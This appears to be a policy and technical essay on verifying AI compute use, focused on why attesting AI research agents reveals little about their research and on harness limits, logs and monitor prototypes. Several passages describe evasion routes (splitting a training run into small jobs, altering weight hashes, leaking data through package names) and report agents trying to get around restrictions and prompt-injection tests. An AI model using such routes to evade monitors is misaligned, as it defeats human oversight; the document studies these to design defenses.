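| Memory challenges | Signs that a chip's memory had no room for a hidden model | A device key that can help show which GPU answered |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proof of selected calculations without trusting a chip maker | Cheap evidence about the many jobs that are too expensive to prove |
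| Power and current | Signs of work by any program on the chip | A record of which inference program started during the baseline recording |

If the inspector distrusts the chip makers, the right-hand column loses most of its value, but the middle column keeps its value. Attestation also doesn't fully solve the baseline problem, because it can confirm that the declared inference program started but can't rule out a second program running beside it. Someone still has to watch the recording.

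All these checks cover only the data center being inspected. To learn about a second site, the inspector depends on the other layers in Baker and colleagues' scheme, such as whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

### Testing the combination

The AViD workshop covered nearly all of these methods, and its summary concludes that many are not ready to deploy at scale. According to the summary, current confidential computing is generally unsuitable for large-scale training or for running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. The summary also concludes that evidence from trusted hardware inside an adversary's data center is probably not enough on its own if the adversary is a state. Participants named training as a direction for future research, since most work so far concerns models already in use.

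The company Lucid Computing is building a testbed for several methods used together. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the project, in which the company will add monitoring equipment to two servers with a total of 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute. The servers will continue to do the institute's normal work. The tests concern claims about where the computing takes place, what it is used for, and which model is loaded. Attestation supports the claim about the model, while power and network readings help check the declared use.

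The institute will direct an independent team that tries to defeat the system. Lucid Computing will not see the test plan in advance, and the two sides will publish the results even if the system fails. The project is due to run for 18 months. Its targets include detecting unauthorized movement of the GPUs and network traffic above an agreed limit, and estimating computation from power use to within 10%.

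An independent attack would fill a gap in the evidence, because most researchers have so far tested their own methods against evasions they thought of themselves. Lucid cites an assessment in which Amodo, a developer of verification systems, rated the security of replay servers, the installation of network taps and physical security as "not on track". Amodo also found that nobody had begun independent attacks on replay.

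Lucid acknowledges that 16 GPUs are not a frontier cluster and that nobody has solved scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips. Its system can't check undeclared computing on machines without its equipment, and Lucid says the system is not strong enough for a treaty. The 10% target is also far from what completeness requires. In the 10,000-GPU data center, an error of that size would amount to 1,000 GPUs, ten times the 1% diversion.

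## Why attesting an AI research agent does not reveal its research

Even if outside checks account for every GPU-hour in the 10,000-GPU data center and every workload certificate is accurate, the inspector may still not know what the operator is researching if the declared program is an AI research agent. Such an agent is a language model that plans research, writes and runs code, and starts further jobs. Ordinary software called the harness feeds the model its inputs and carries out its tool calls. The agent's code usually runs in a sandbox, an enclosed environment with limited access to other systems. An attestation report can identify the model, the harness and the sandbox, but most of what the agent does depends on text and code that did not exist when the machine took its measurements.

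### A fixed program and an open-ended one

A conventional training run is a fixed calculation:

finished weights = F(starting weights, training code, dataset, settings)

The operator can hash everything in the brackets before the run starts. The settings include a seed, the number from which the program generates its random choices. Apart from rounding differences and breakdowns, the hashed items determine the finished weights. After reading the training script once, an inspector knows roughly what thousands of GPUs will do for the next 90 days.

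An agent works in a loop. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, define it as a core, which is the language model, and a set of tools. At each step, the core reads the transcript so far and produces some text and a list of tool calls. The harness runs the tools and adds their results to the transcript:

(textₙ, callsₙ) = Core(transcriptₙ)
transcriptₙ₊₁ = transcriptₙ + textₙ + callsₙ + resultsₙ

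The operator can hash the core and the list of tools in advance, but not the transcript, which grows as the agent works. One of a research agent's tools runs whatever program the core has just written, so a transcript can lead to almost any computation.

| What shapes the run | Training script | AI research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hashed before the run | Hashed before the run |
| Code | Hashed before the run | Harness and sandbox hashed before the run, but the agent writes more code later |
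| Data | Hashed before the run | Prompts, files and tool results arrive during the run |
| Random choices | Fixed by the seed | Fixed by the seed only if every prompt and tool result is the same |
| What an inspector learns by reading it all in advance | What the run will do | What the agent has permission to do |

A language model picks each token at random from several likely ones, and these choices affect the script it writes. If a short script contains 300 places where the model could reasonably write either of two tokens, the same prompt could produce about 10⁹⁰ different scripts. Most of the differences would be trivial, such as the name of a variable, but some would change what the script does.

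Grigor and colleagues argue that existing methods for proving a computation correct do not suit agents, because those methods cover "a single computation of a fixed program". An agent combines models, tools and sometimes people over many steps.

### One hash for two jobs

Consider two jobs in the data center. In one, an engineer asks an agent to fix a data loader, the part of a training program that reads examples from disk and passes them to the GPUs. In the other, a researcher asks the same agent to design and train a successor to the company's best model. Invented certificates for the two agents might look like this:

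| Field | Fixing a data loader | Training a successor |
|---|---|---|
| Boot measurements | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Harness and sandbox | b6e2 | b6e2 |
| Model weights | 3f52 | 3f52 |
| System prompt and safety filter | d418 | d418 |
| Inputs | 19d3 | e7a8 |
| Outputs | 40bf | 8c15 |

The two certificates differ only in the hashes of the inputs and outputs, which would also differ between two data-loader repairs. The inspector has no reference values for these hashes because nobody could list the acceptable conversations in advance.

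The successor job would eventually leave other traces. If the agent starts a training run on 1,000 GPUs, that run needs its own certificate, with a program hash the inspector has never seen. The inspector could reject every unfamiliar program, but that would stop nearly all other research along with the hidden training run, since an experiment usually requires new code. If the inspector accepts unfamiliar programs, the certificate shows only that some program ran.

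The data loader may also be the one that the successor's training run needs, in which case both agents are working on the successor.

### How much AI research agents already do

Operators already run such agents in large numbers. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies publish three kinds of figures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in the company's first results, its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is the fourth of five levels of automation on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. At that level, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person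 supervises. At the fifth level, AI would find the problem, decide what to do, and build, test and deploy the solution alone. Anthropic said Claude had not reached that level in any area it measured.

About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An inspector could probably confirm a count of running agents from attestation reports, since each agent runs a known harness. The reports could not confirm the 26%, because that figure depends on who set the task and how much help the agent needed. Anthropic worked it out from internal records, including Slack messages.

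In the autumn, METR, an independent nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that development could speed up further. So agents that do large parts of the work under supervision are common, but an agent that designs a successor model without help is still hypothetical.

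A short instruction can already lead to a lot of work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that one Anthropic model could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure. It also describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the maximum score 15 months later.

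### Code written after the measurement

Measured boot hashes each component before it runs. The sandbox's measurement includes the Python interpreter. The interpreter reads a new script as ordinary text, so the interpreter's hash is the same whether the script sorts a list or trains a model.

A system can measure a new script when it runs, as Schambach and colleagues' system does, but the inspector still needs an approved value to compare with the hash. If an agent has just written the script, somebody would have to read and approve it before the agent could continue.

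Lists of approved software were a problem long before agents. Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) pointed out in *Semantic Remote Attestation* that users apply patches in different combinations, so the number of legitimate versions grows exponentially with the number of patches. With 20 optional patches, there are 2²⁰ versions, or just over a million, even if their order makes no difference. The software company could in principle list all of those versions, but no such list exists for an agent's scripts.

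If each of 30,000 agents wrote one new program an hour, an inspector would receive 720,000 programs a day. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each and worked eight hours a day could read 48, so the inspector would need 15,000 reviewers. AI companies have met a similar limit with their own staff. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the slowest step as Claude writes more of Anthropic's code. An inspector would also have to work out what the code is for, which Anthropic's reviewers already know.

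Reviewing new code is therefore mainly a problem of speed and labor. Better tools could reduce this problem, and an inspector could restrict what unreviewed code can access.

### Purpose is not a property of the computation

Other rules would be hard to check even if the inspector had unlimited time to read every program. Dario Amodei's proposed 14-day limit would forbid a company to use a new model to make models more capable, so compliance depends on what people intend to do with the model's work. Measurements could help enforce a simpler rule, that nobody may load the new model's weights on a research server for 14 days, because each server's certificate contains the hash of the weights.

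Two operators might run the same program on the same data for different reasons. For example, a test of how well a model finds security flaws in software can support a safety report or help researchers choose which version of the model to train further. The code, inputs, outputs and electricity use would be identical. The purpose becomes apparent only when someone uses the result, perhaps weeks later in another building.

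Allen and colleagues describe an automated decision as a chain that begins with a person's intent, such as wanting a car to stop at stop signs. Someone writes a program to carry out that intent, and the program turns camera images into a command to brake. A trusted computer can certify that the command came from that program and those images, but not that the program reflects the person's intent. In this example, the person wants the program to do what they meant. An inspector has a harder problem, because an operator that breaks a rule will try to hide its intent.

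An inspector would have to take part of a purpose-based declaration on trust. Anthropic, for example, says that in one week in July about 6% of the computing it used for AI research went to safety work, and that the share was about 12% for research that AI drove. With attested certificates, an inspector could check the total GPU-hours in such a declaration. To check the 6%, the inspector would have to agree with Anthropic about which experiments count as safety work, and many experiments aim at both safety and usefulness. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for instance, makes it safer and also more useful to customers.

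An operator can declare a purpose for each job, as Dean and Larsen suggest. The inspector can then interview staff and compare the declarations with planning documents and with what the company later builds. Like a financial auditor's evidence, this is evidence about people and organizations, and it depends more on access to them than on the chips.

### Results that leave as an idea

Most proposals for checking AI development look for large training runs, which need many chips for a long time and produce a large file of weights. Research can produce something much smaller. Suppose agents run 300 experiments on small models and find a change to the training method that halves the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. If each experiment takes 10²¹ operations, a thousandth of the strict threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, it would need about 278 GPU-hours on GPUs that do 10¹⁵ operations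 per second, or about a day and a half on one eight-GPU server. All 300, spread over 60 days, would use about 0.6% of the data center's capacity.

The operator could declare all of these experiments accurately. The discovery might fit in a 200-word paragraph of about 1,200 bytes, roughly a billionth the size of a one-terabyte model. An employee could remember it and use it at another site or for another company. The next model would then need half as much computing, so a limit on the size of training runs would permit a model about as capable as one that previously needed twice the limit.

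Some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, so the operator might need a bigger run to confirm the discovery. But the rules might already allow that run. A cap on all research computing would reduce the number of experiments, though the inspector still would not learn their results.

Anthropic takes the value of such information seriously. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of the removed passages were hard even to describe without revealing their contents. McCandlish wrote that publishing the causes of the speedup "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", and acknowledged that the removals make METR's work harder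 to check.

Anthropic's decision to remove the passages suggests that a few pages of text can contain valuable results of AI research. It doesn't prove that the passages would have sped up its rivals, because Anthropic also has commercial reasons for secrecy, as McCandlish said. Inspections usually protect secrets by letting out only a small amount of data, but this protection is weaker when the secret is itself small. A limit of 1,000 bits would stop anyone from taking a model's weights but would leave room for about 20 words of advice.

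### What Rice's theorem rules out

An inspector who can't read every program can't fully rely on software to determine what each one does. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given property of input-output behavior, such as outputting a trained model. This result, known as Rice's theorem, applies to any such property that some programs have and others lack.

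The proof is short. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for "outputs a trained model". Take any program P and write a new program Q that does two things:

1. It runs P and ignores the result.
2. It outputs a trained model that is stored inside Q.

Q outputs a trained model if P eventually finishes, and never reaches the second step if P runs forever. The perfect checker could therefore determine whether any program P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that in every case, so the perfect checker can't exist.

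The theorem rules out only a checker that handles every program and never makes a mistake or declines to answer. Plenty of useful checks remain:

- **Refusing unclear programs.** A checker can avoid ever approving a bad program if it may reject some good ones. Many programming languages already work this way, refusing to run code whose data types they can't confirm.
- **Restricting how people write programs.** If a job is a form with a few fields, the inspector can read off its limits. A form that allows at most eight GPUs for 24 hours permits at most 8 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 operations, about 7 × 10²⁰, whatever model the operator trains.
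- **Watching the program run.** Rice's theorem concerns everything a program might ever do. A monitor needs to know only what the program is doing now, for example whether it has just opened a network connection.
- **Setting a time limit.** The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited time and memory. An inspector can rerun a one-hour job and see what it did with the inputs it received.

The theorem applies to an ordinary training script as much as to an agent's code. An inspector can still check the script because there is only one, a person can read it, and the operator can rewrite any part the inspector finds obscure. An agent's harness can run any program the agent writes, so the inspector can easily tell that it could train a model, but knowing this doesn't help.

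The same computation can serve a permitted or a forbidden purpose, so even a checker that could perfectly determine what a program computes could not determine its purpose. Rice's theorem, which limits what such checkers can determine, therefore has little bearing on purpose.

### Earlier attempts to attest behavior

In 2004, soon after computer scientists began to develop remote attestation, Haldar and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, complained that a signed hash certifies which program is running but not whether it follows some security rule, which is what the remote party wants to know. A user who trusts the program because of its hash is relying on the vendor's promises about how it behaves.

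Under a proposal called semantic remote attestation, conventional attestation would cover a machine's software up to and including a trusted virtual machine that runs Java programs. The virtual machine would then examine or monitor each program and report its behavior to the remote party. Java programs are easier to analyze than ordinary compiled code because they keep information about their own structure. The remote party could also send its own test program for the virtual machine to run.

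Their prototype monitored a simplified file-sharing network. In such networks, a dishonest computer can claim to have files it lacks or give another computer's network address as its own, and attackers had used this to flood other machines with traffic. The monitor read each outgoing message and checked that the address in it belonged to the sender and that any file offered was on the sender's disk. Sending 5,000 messages took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without the monitor. The prototype did not use a security chip, so its certificates were only as trustworthy as the operating system.

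Both of these rules are narrow, and someone could write them down before the program ran. Haldar and colleagues admitted that few existing program analysis methods answered the questions a remote party would ask. They suggested that one exception might be information flow analysis, which traces where data can travel inside a program and could show, for example, that the program doesn't leak a confidential result.

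*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes how others took up parts of this idea. In 2006, the PRIMA system extended software measurement toward rules about information flow. In 2009, Kil and colleagues argued that attestation should cover the changing state of a running system as well as its state at startup. In 2023, ARI attested whether machines that control physical equipment had carried out their missions correctly. Each extended attestation to another kind of behavior and needed a definition of correct behavior to compare it with.

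An information-flow rule might be "data from the customer database never reaches the network". An inspector could use a similar rule to confirm that an agent did not read a forbidden dataset. The rule would not help the inspector detect a new training method, because the agent can develop one through its own experiments on permitted data.

Li and colleagues, at Texas Tech University and NVIDIA, apply the idea to AI agents on shared scientific computers. Their system, AEGIS, gives each agent a profile that specifies which files it may read, which network addresses it may contact, which tools it may use, how long it may run, and which projects and agents it may share data with. A monitor in the operating system records the agent's actions and sends a signed summary every second to a central program, which compares it with the profile. In tests, AEGIS detected four kinds of staged attack in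 about half a second and raised no false alarms over 42 harmless actions. One of the four involved several agents working together, and the central program detected it only by comparing their activity.

This is close to what an inspector would need to enforce limits on an agent, but it reveals little about the research. AEGIS catches violations of the profile, and the researchers acknowledge that anything the profile leaves out does not count as a violation. A research agent's profile has to let it read training code, write new code and start GPU jobs, which are the same actions it would take to build a successor. AEGIS also depends on the people who run the computer being honest. In a data center whose operator is under suspicion, an inspector could not trust the operating system, the monitor or the job scheduler unless attestation covered them too. Although half a second is fast, 50 to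 519 bytes typically left the machine before AEGIS detected an attack, and 519 bytes is enough for several sentences.

Grigor and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, instead authenticate what an agent produced. Each agent has an identity document that lists its model and tools and how to check each one, and the document's hash serves as the agent's identity. Every step of the agent's work carries a proof that the listed model or tool produced it. They built a trading agent this way, and each proved decision took 5.8 seconds on average.

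Grigor and colleagues' method assumes that the outside services an agent uses, including the company that runs its model, behave honestly. In the 10,000-GPU data center, that company is the operator, so the proofs would have to come from attested hardware instead. They also warn that even when every output is authentic, a dishonest host can show only the outputs it likes, delay others, or subtly steer the agent. Their design covers one model working through its tasks in order, and they leave groups of cooperating agents to future work. Most importantly, a proof that an agent wrote a training method is evidence only of authorship, so an authentic record of forbidden research would pass every check.

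### Why a complete log is not enough

The operator could log every prompt, every token the model produced, every tool result, and every program the agent wrote. With this log, the weights, and the random seed, an inspector could replay the agent's work in a sealed environment. An exact match would confirm that the log was accurate and leave no uncertainty about what the agent computed.

Storing such a log is practical. Anthropic says its monitors analyzed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If each decision took up 10 kilobytes, a month's log would fill about 10 terabytes, about as much as a dozen copies of a model with 405 billion weights. The main difficulty is understanding the log. At ten seconds per decision, reading a month's entries would take about 2.8 million hours, a year's work for 1,500 people.

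Anthropic handles this volume with software. One automated monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked more than 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. Another system reviews transcripts afterwards. Each week it flags about 100,000 for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious reach a person. These figures concern agents that misbehave, for example by trying to get around a restriction. Such a system would have no basis for flagging an agent that obediently carries out research its company has promised not to do.

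An inspector's monitors would have to find the research in the agent's logs, which may not contain enough to identify it. Suppose a log shows that an agent changed one number in a training program from 0.9 to 0.95 and that the model's error fell by 3%. Replay would confirm both facts, but not whether the change corrected a mistake in one experiment or was the discovery that makes the next model possible. A researcher who knew the company's plans might be able to tell, but those plans may exist only in conversations between people. The operator could also divide a project among 40 agents, each with a harmless-looking task, so that no single transcript described the whole.

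METR's experience suggests that even good access would not settle every question. To study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR's researchers had the company's internal data, test scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff who had no evident reason to mislead them. METR still reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. An inspector looking for one concealed project would also face an operator trying to make the evidence ambiguous.

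A full log is still worth keeping. If an operator later releases a model that should have been impossible under the rules, investigators could search the log for the work that led to it, and that prospect could deter violations. The inspector would need access to the log or to a copy whose hashes show that it has not been altered. But the log also contains every idea the operator's agents have produced, which makes it one of the most valuable things a rival could steal. The operator would probably insist that only an agreed program read it, inside a sealed environment. That program would have to recognize forbidden research in text and code that nobody had seen before.

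## What attestation can limit and record around an AI research agent

An inspector can learn little about an AI agent's research from the agent's hash, but can still check the conditions in which the agent works. The operator declares which tools the agent may use, which computers it may contact, how much computing it may use and which records the harness must keep, rather than predicting what the agent will do. These rules are ordinary code and settings that exist before the agent starts, so the boot process can measure them and the processor can sign the result.

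The two agents in the earlier example, one repairing a data loader and the other designing a successor to the company's best model, share a harness. If that harness won't start any job on more than eight GPUs, neither agent can use it to launch a frontier training run, even if the researcher asks for one. The inspector can learn this by reading the harness once, without reading the thousands of scripts the agents write later.

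*Proof of Execution* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Existing standards such as SLSA document how software was built, while the paper's system documents whether a live agent stayed within a contract listing its permitted actions, and keeps enough context to replay the run. The paper examines whether an attacker who had corrupted the planning model could still obtain a valid record for a run outside the contract.

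### Limits that a harness can enforce

Because the harness carries out the agent's tool calls, it can apply a limit before anything happens. An environment declaration for one agent might contain these invented entries:

| What the operator declares | Sample entry | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Edit files, run Python, start a GPU job | Refuses any other tool call |
| Network destinations | The company's code store and a fixed copy of public software packages | Gives the sandbox no network connection and forwards only permitted requests |
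| Computing budget | 10²³ operations in total, 64 GPUs at a time | Subtracts each job from the budget before starting it |
| Outgoing data | 10 megabytes a day | Counts the bytes and stops at the limit |
| Log | Every prompt, tool call and result | Writes each entry before it acts |
| Further jobs | Only through the harness | Gives each job a declaration of its own |

Limiting an agent to a list of approved network destinations doesn't prevent leaks if one of those destinations passes information on. For example, if the agent may contact a server that fetches public software packages on request, it could ask for a package with a made-up name that encodes part of a secret, and the server would send that name to the outside world. Keeping a fixed copy of the packages inside the data center closes this route.

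The harness can't easily count the operations that a GPU performs, but it can record how many GPUs a job uses and for how long. It can then count each job as if its GPUs ran at top speed throughout. This overstates the work whenever the GPUs wait for data, but never understates it. All servers must share a single counter. Otherwise, an agent could start jobs on several servers at once, and each server could allow its job to use the same remaining budget. The counter must also be stored where the operator can't change it, or the operator could restore an older copy of the disk and recover budget that the agent has already used.

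A limit on outgoing data works well against the theft of a whole model, but less well against the theft of small files or text. At 10 megabytes a day, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 270 years. Sending out a 100-megabyte LoRA file would take ten days, and one day's limit would allow more than 8,000 paragraphs the length of the training discovery described earlier.

For models that the agent trains itself, the harness could also encrypt the finished weights with a key that exists only inside attested machines. The operator could then run the model only on servers that pass attestation, because it would have no unencrypted copy. An operator with other machines could still repeat the training on them from the same code and data. Operators would also want a guarantee that losing the key wouldn't mean losing a valuable model.

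*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a system that writes a record of each action to an append-only log before letting the action proceed. Each record contains the action, the person or program that authorized it, the version of the rules in force, the decision, and the hash of the previous record. If the machine crashes between logging an action and carrying it out, the log will list an action that never happened, which is easier to sort out than an action with no record.

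An append-only log protects against tampering by the agent, but in a data center the operator might also tamper with it. *Right to History* (2026) presents a log for agents on personal computers, built on the same kind of Merkle tree as public software logs. According to the paper, its guarantees would extend to an adversary who controls the computer only if the logging program ran inside a trusted execution environment. An inspector could also have each harness send out the latest hash in its log every minute, so that the operator could not rewrite earlier entries without causing a mismatch. At 48 bytes per hash, this would take about 69 kilobytes a day.

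Sokolov compares an agent's log to the logbook an aircraft's crew writes, and a hardware report to a flight recorder the manufacturer seals. The log records who authorized an action and why, and the hardware report gives evidence about the machine. An inspector needs the two bound together, because a log of properly authorized actions means little if the machine that wrote it failed attestation. Sokolov adds that to replay an agent's output, the harness would have to record, besides the output itself, the model's sampling settings and the initial state of the random-number generator.

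### Adding up 200 small jobs

A budget for one agent does not stop an operator from dividing a large project into small ones. A job on 64 GPUs for one day takes at most

64 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 5.5 × 10²¹ operations

or about a 181st of the 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's strict threshold. An inspector who looks at jobs one by one would probably pass it. Two hundred such jobs come to 1.1 × 10²⁴, which is over the threshold, and they could be a single training run in 200 pieces if each job loads the weights that the previous one saved. At one job a day, the project would occupy 0.64% of the data center's GPUs for 200 days. That is less than the undeclared 1% that worries the inspector, and here the operator would have declared every hour of it.

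Linked declarations make the total visible. When an agent's session begins, the harness signs an opening declaration. Whenever the agent starts a job, the harness creates a declaration for it that includes the hash of the session's declaration, which becomes the job's parent. If the job starts further jobs, their declarations name it as their parent in turn. In this invented series, the session's hash is 5ad0:

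| Declaration | Parent | Starting weights | Finished weights | Running total of operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 5ad0 | None | 77b1 | 5.5 × 10²¹ |
| Job 2 | 5ad0 | 77b1 | 2f96 | 1.1 × 10²² |
| Job 180 | 5ad0 | c3e0 | 84da | 9.95 × 10²³ |
| Job 181 | 5ad0 | 84da | 1b6f | 1.001 × 10²⁴ |
| Job 200 | 5ad0 | 9e27 | d50c | 1.106 × 10²⁴ |

The inspector's program finds every declaration that lists 5ad0 as its parent, then every declaration that lists one of those as its parent, and adds up the operations. Job 181 takes the total over the threshold. A harness that keeps the total itself can refuse the job instead of reporting it afterwards. With the sample budget of 10²³ operations, it would refuse the nineteenth job.

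The operator could avoid a common parent by having 200 employees start one job each. The weights would still connect the jobs, because the hash of the finished weights from one job matches the hash of the starting weights in the next. AuditableLLM already does something similar for changes to a finished model. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for AI agents, reports that AuditableLLM records each round of further training as an entry that refers to the previous one. The survey found no audit-log standard in wide use, so an inspector who deals with several companies would first have to get them to agree on a format.

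A cheating operator could break the chain of weights between two jobs by changing one number in the weights file, which gives the file a new hash and makes it look like an unrelated model. To prevent this, the harness can refuse to load weights unless they are on an approved list or came out of a declared job. The rule would have to cover every large file, since a program can read weights from a file labeled as training data. Jobs can also contribute to one another without passing on weights, for example when one model writes the training data for the next, so the declarations should link datasets as well.

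Someone must also decide how far back to count operations. Almost every job at an AI company builds on an earlier model. If that model took 10²⁵ operations to train and those operations count, even a five-minute adjustment would exceed the threshold. One solution is to count only the operations since the last model the inspector approved. An operator would then want frequent approvals, because each one resets the total to zero.

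The links cover only jobs that start through an attested harness. An employee who starts a job on an ordinary server creates no declaration, so the inspector has to find that job with the outside checks.

### What researchers have built

Omega, described in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025), is the fullest prototype of an attested environment. It is for customers who run agents on a cloud company's machines and don't want to have to trust that company. It uses AMD's confidential virtual machines with an NVIDIA H100 and puts many agents in one virtual machine, which is divided into privilege levels. A small monitor has the most authority, the program that manages the agents has less, and the agents and the language model have the least. An agent has no network connection of its own, so every request to a tool or another agent goes through the managing program.

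That program checks each request against rules written in a small language. A rule can name the permitted servers and functions, restrict what the agent may write to a file, require a person's approval, or limit how many times the agent may call a function. Each log entry gets a number from a counter that only goes up, which exposes a cloud company that restores an old copy. When a task ends, the customer gets the result with a report that covers the hashes of the model, the agent's rules, the customer's rules, the input and the output. If an inspector took the customer's role and wrote the customer's rules, this report would be close to the certificate the inspector would want.

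Bodea and colleagues tested the rules on five kinds of attack in which hidden instructions tried to misdirect an agent, for example into emailing a customer's passwords. The attacks succeeded 90 to 100% of the time without the rules and never with them, though in one category the defense was to ask a person for confirmation, which would be impractical for 30,000 agents. Agents could still do their tasks with the rules on. One model chose the right tool for 99% of prompts normally, 71% under attack, and 81% under attack with the rules on. Each check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for the model's own calculation.

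The experiments tested Omega's rules more than its isolation. The tools were stand-ins, and the researchers wrote each rule with the attack in mind. The prototype also ran without the privilege levels and trusted boot process that the design depends on, so the experiments could not show whether an agent can break out of its level. Bodea and colleagues exclude physical and side-channel attacks. Omega's agents use the GPU only by requesting text from the language model, whereas a research agent has to run its own programs on it.

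*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to attest an agent's rules while keeping the agent private. An open-source guardrail, a program that screens the agent's inputs and outputs, runs inside a wrapper. The wrapper starts first, and the chip measures it before the developer loads the secret agent. Everything the agent receives or sends then passes through the wrapper. For each answer, the hardware signs a report that contains the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the question and answer. An AI company could use this arrangement to show an inspector the agent's limits without showing its prompts.

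The researchers ran the system on Amazon's cloud with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Producing and screening an answer took 25 to 38% longer than on an ordinary server, and each signed report added about a tenth of a second. The protected server cost about 18 times as much per hour because the whole program had to stay in memory. The checking program detected every alteration the researchers tried, whether to the guardrail's code, the report or the answer. But they warn against calling the result a proof of safety, because the developer can use a copy of the open-source guardrail to search for wording that gets past it, and the guardrail also makes mistakes.

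AEGIS, the monitor that Li and colleagues built for shared scientific computers, detects forbidden actions after they have begun instead of blocking them. Depending on how serious the violation is, it can slow the agent down, withdraw its access to shared files, suspend its job, or end the job and cancel its credentials. The profile of what the agent may do is signed and tied to its job number, so nobody can substitute a more permissive one. A person can write the profile, or a language model can draft it from the task description, though the researchers say high-security uses still need human review.

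Which attacks AEGIS catches depends on the details of the profile. When Li and colleagues switched off any one of four specialized checks, AEGIS missed the attack that check was meant for, and a profile that listed only file paths caught none of the four. One check raises an alarm when an agent writes a file and another agent soon reads it, a sign that they are secretly passing information. Research agents on a shared project constantly do this with permission. Checking more often shortens the detection delay, from five seconds with a report every ten seconds to a twentieth of a second with ten reports a second, and uses less than half a percent of the processor's time. An inspector who cares about secrets would still prefer Omega's approach of checking first.

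The verifiable execution traces of Grigor and colleagues suit an agent whose parts run in different places. For an internet service, they use a notarized record of the encrypted connection, which proves what the service sent but typically makes a call take up to three times as long. For public data such as market prices, a small relay program in a trusted execution environment adds less overhead. An inspector could use these proofs to confirm that a dataset in an agent's log came from the website listed there. If every session also had a numbered declaration, a host that ran an agent many times and presented only the run it liked would leave gaps in the numbering.

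None of these systems includes a budget that jobs share across a cluster or declarations that pass from parent to child. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists tying each entry in an agent's log to an attested machine as an open gap. It predicts that closing this gap will take considerable engineering work because agents are unpredictable, need a lot of memory and produce their output gradually.

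### Rules that a harness can check

A harness can compare a number with a limit or a hash with a list, but it can't determine whether an experiment brings dangerous AI closer. Someone therefore has to translate the purpose of each rule into checks the harness can run, and each translation loses part of that purpose.

| Intended rule | Version that a harness can check | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
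| No large training run without approval | No family of linked jobs may exceed 10²⁴ operations | A better training method found in small experiments |
| No AI research with a new model for 14 days | Research sandboxes refuse the new model's hash for 14 days | Researchers who consult the model through the customer service |
| Model weights stay in the data center | Each agent may send out 10 megabytes a day | A description of how to train the model |
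| Agents do only safety research | Agents may use only listed datasets and tests | Safety experiments that also make models more capable |

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Many doubted that anyone could draw effective red lines around it. One of them said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying danger.

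A computing limit low enough to prevent discoveries that need little computing would stop nearly all research in the data center, including the permitted kind. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers found about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100 GPUs or around 10²¹ operations. The 64-GPU job uses that many operations in a little over four hours.

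A budget might still slow an operator, because some discoveries need a larger run to confirm them. Scher cites research showing that the benefit of several important methods changes with the size of the training run. The operator would have to risk using an untested method in its next approved run or request a larger test, which the inspector would see. The size of this effect is uncertain, because Scher also reports disagreement over how much a shortage of computing power slows AI research.

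Another way to write a checkable rule is to restrict the agents themselves. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, says that if catastrophically dangerous models existed, inspectors would have to either monitor what models do for forbidden uses, such as AI research, or confirm that chips run only approved models. Checking models against an approved list requires no judgment about purpose, and attestation supports it well. But the checks would have to cover every small cluster able to run a dangerous model, and if the approved models could do AI research, inspectors would still have to monitor what they do.

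### AI review of the logs

Since no harness can check the purpose of an experiment, Scher suggests having an AI system screen all code, experiment records and research documents at high-risk companies and report only apparent violations. He says it would be difficult to ensure that the review happens every time and that the reviewer does it well.

Attestation can help ensure that an agent's programs are reviewed. A measured harness can send each new program to a reviewing model and refuse to run it until the model answers, and the certificate can include that model's hash. An inspector would then know that a particular model had read every program, much as users of Jin and colleagues' system know that a guardrail has read every answer.

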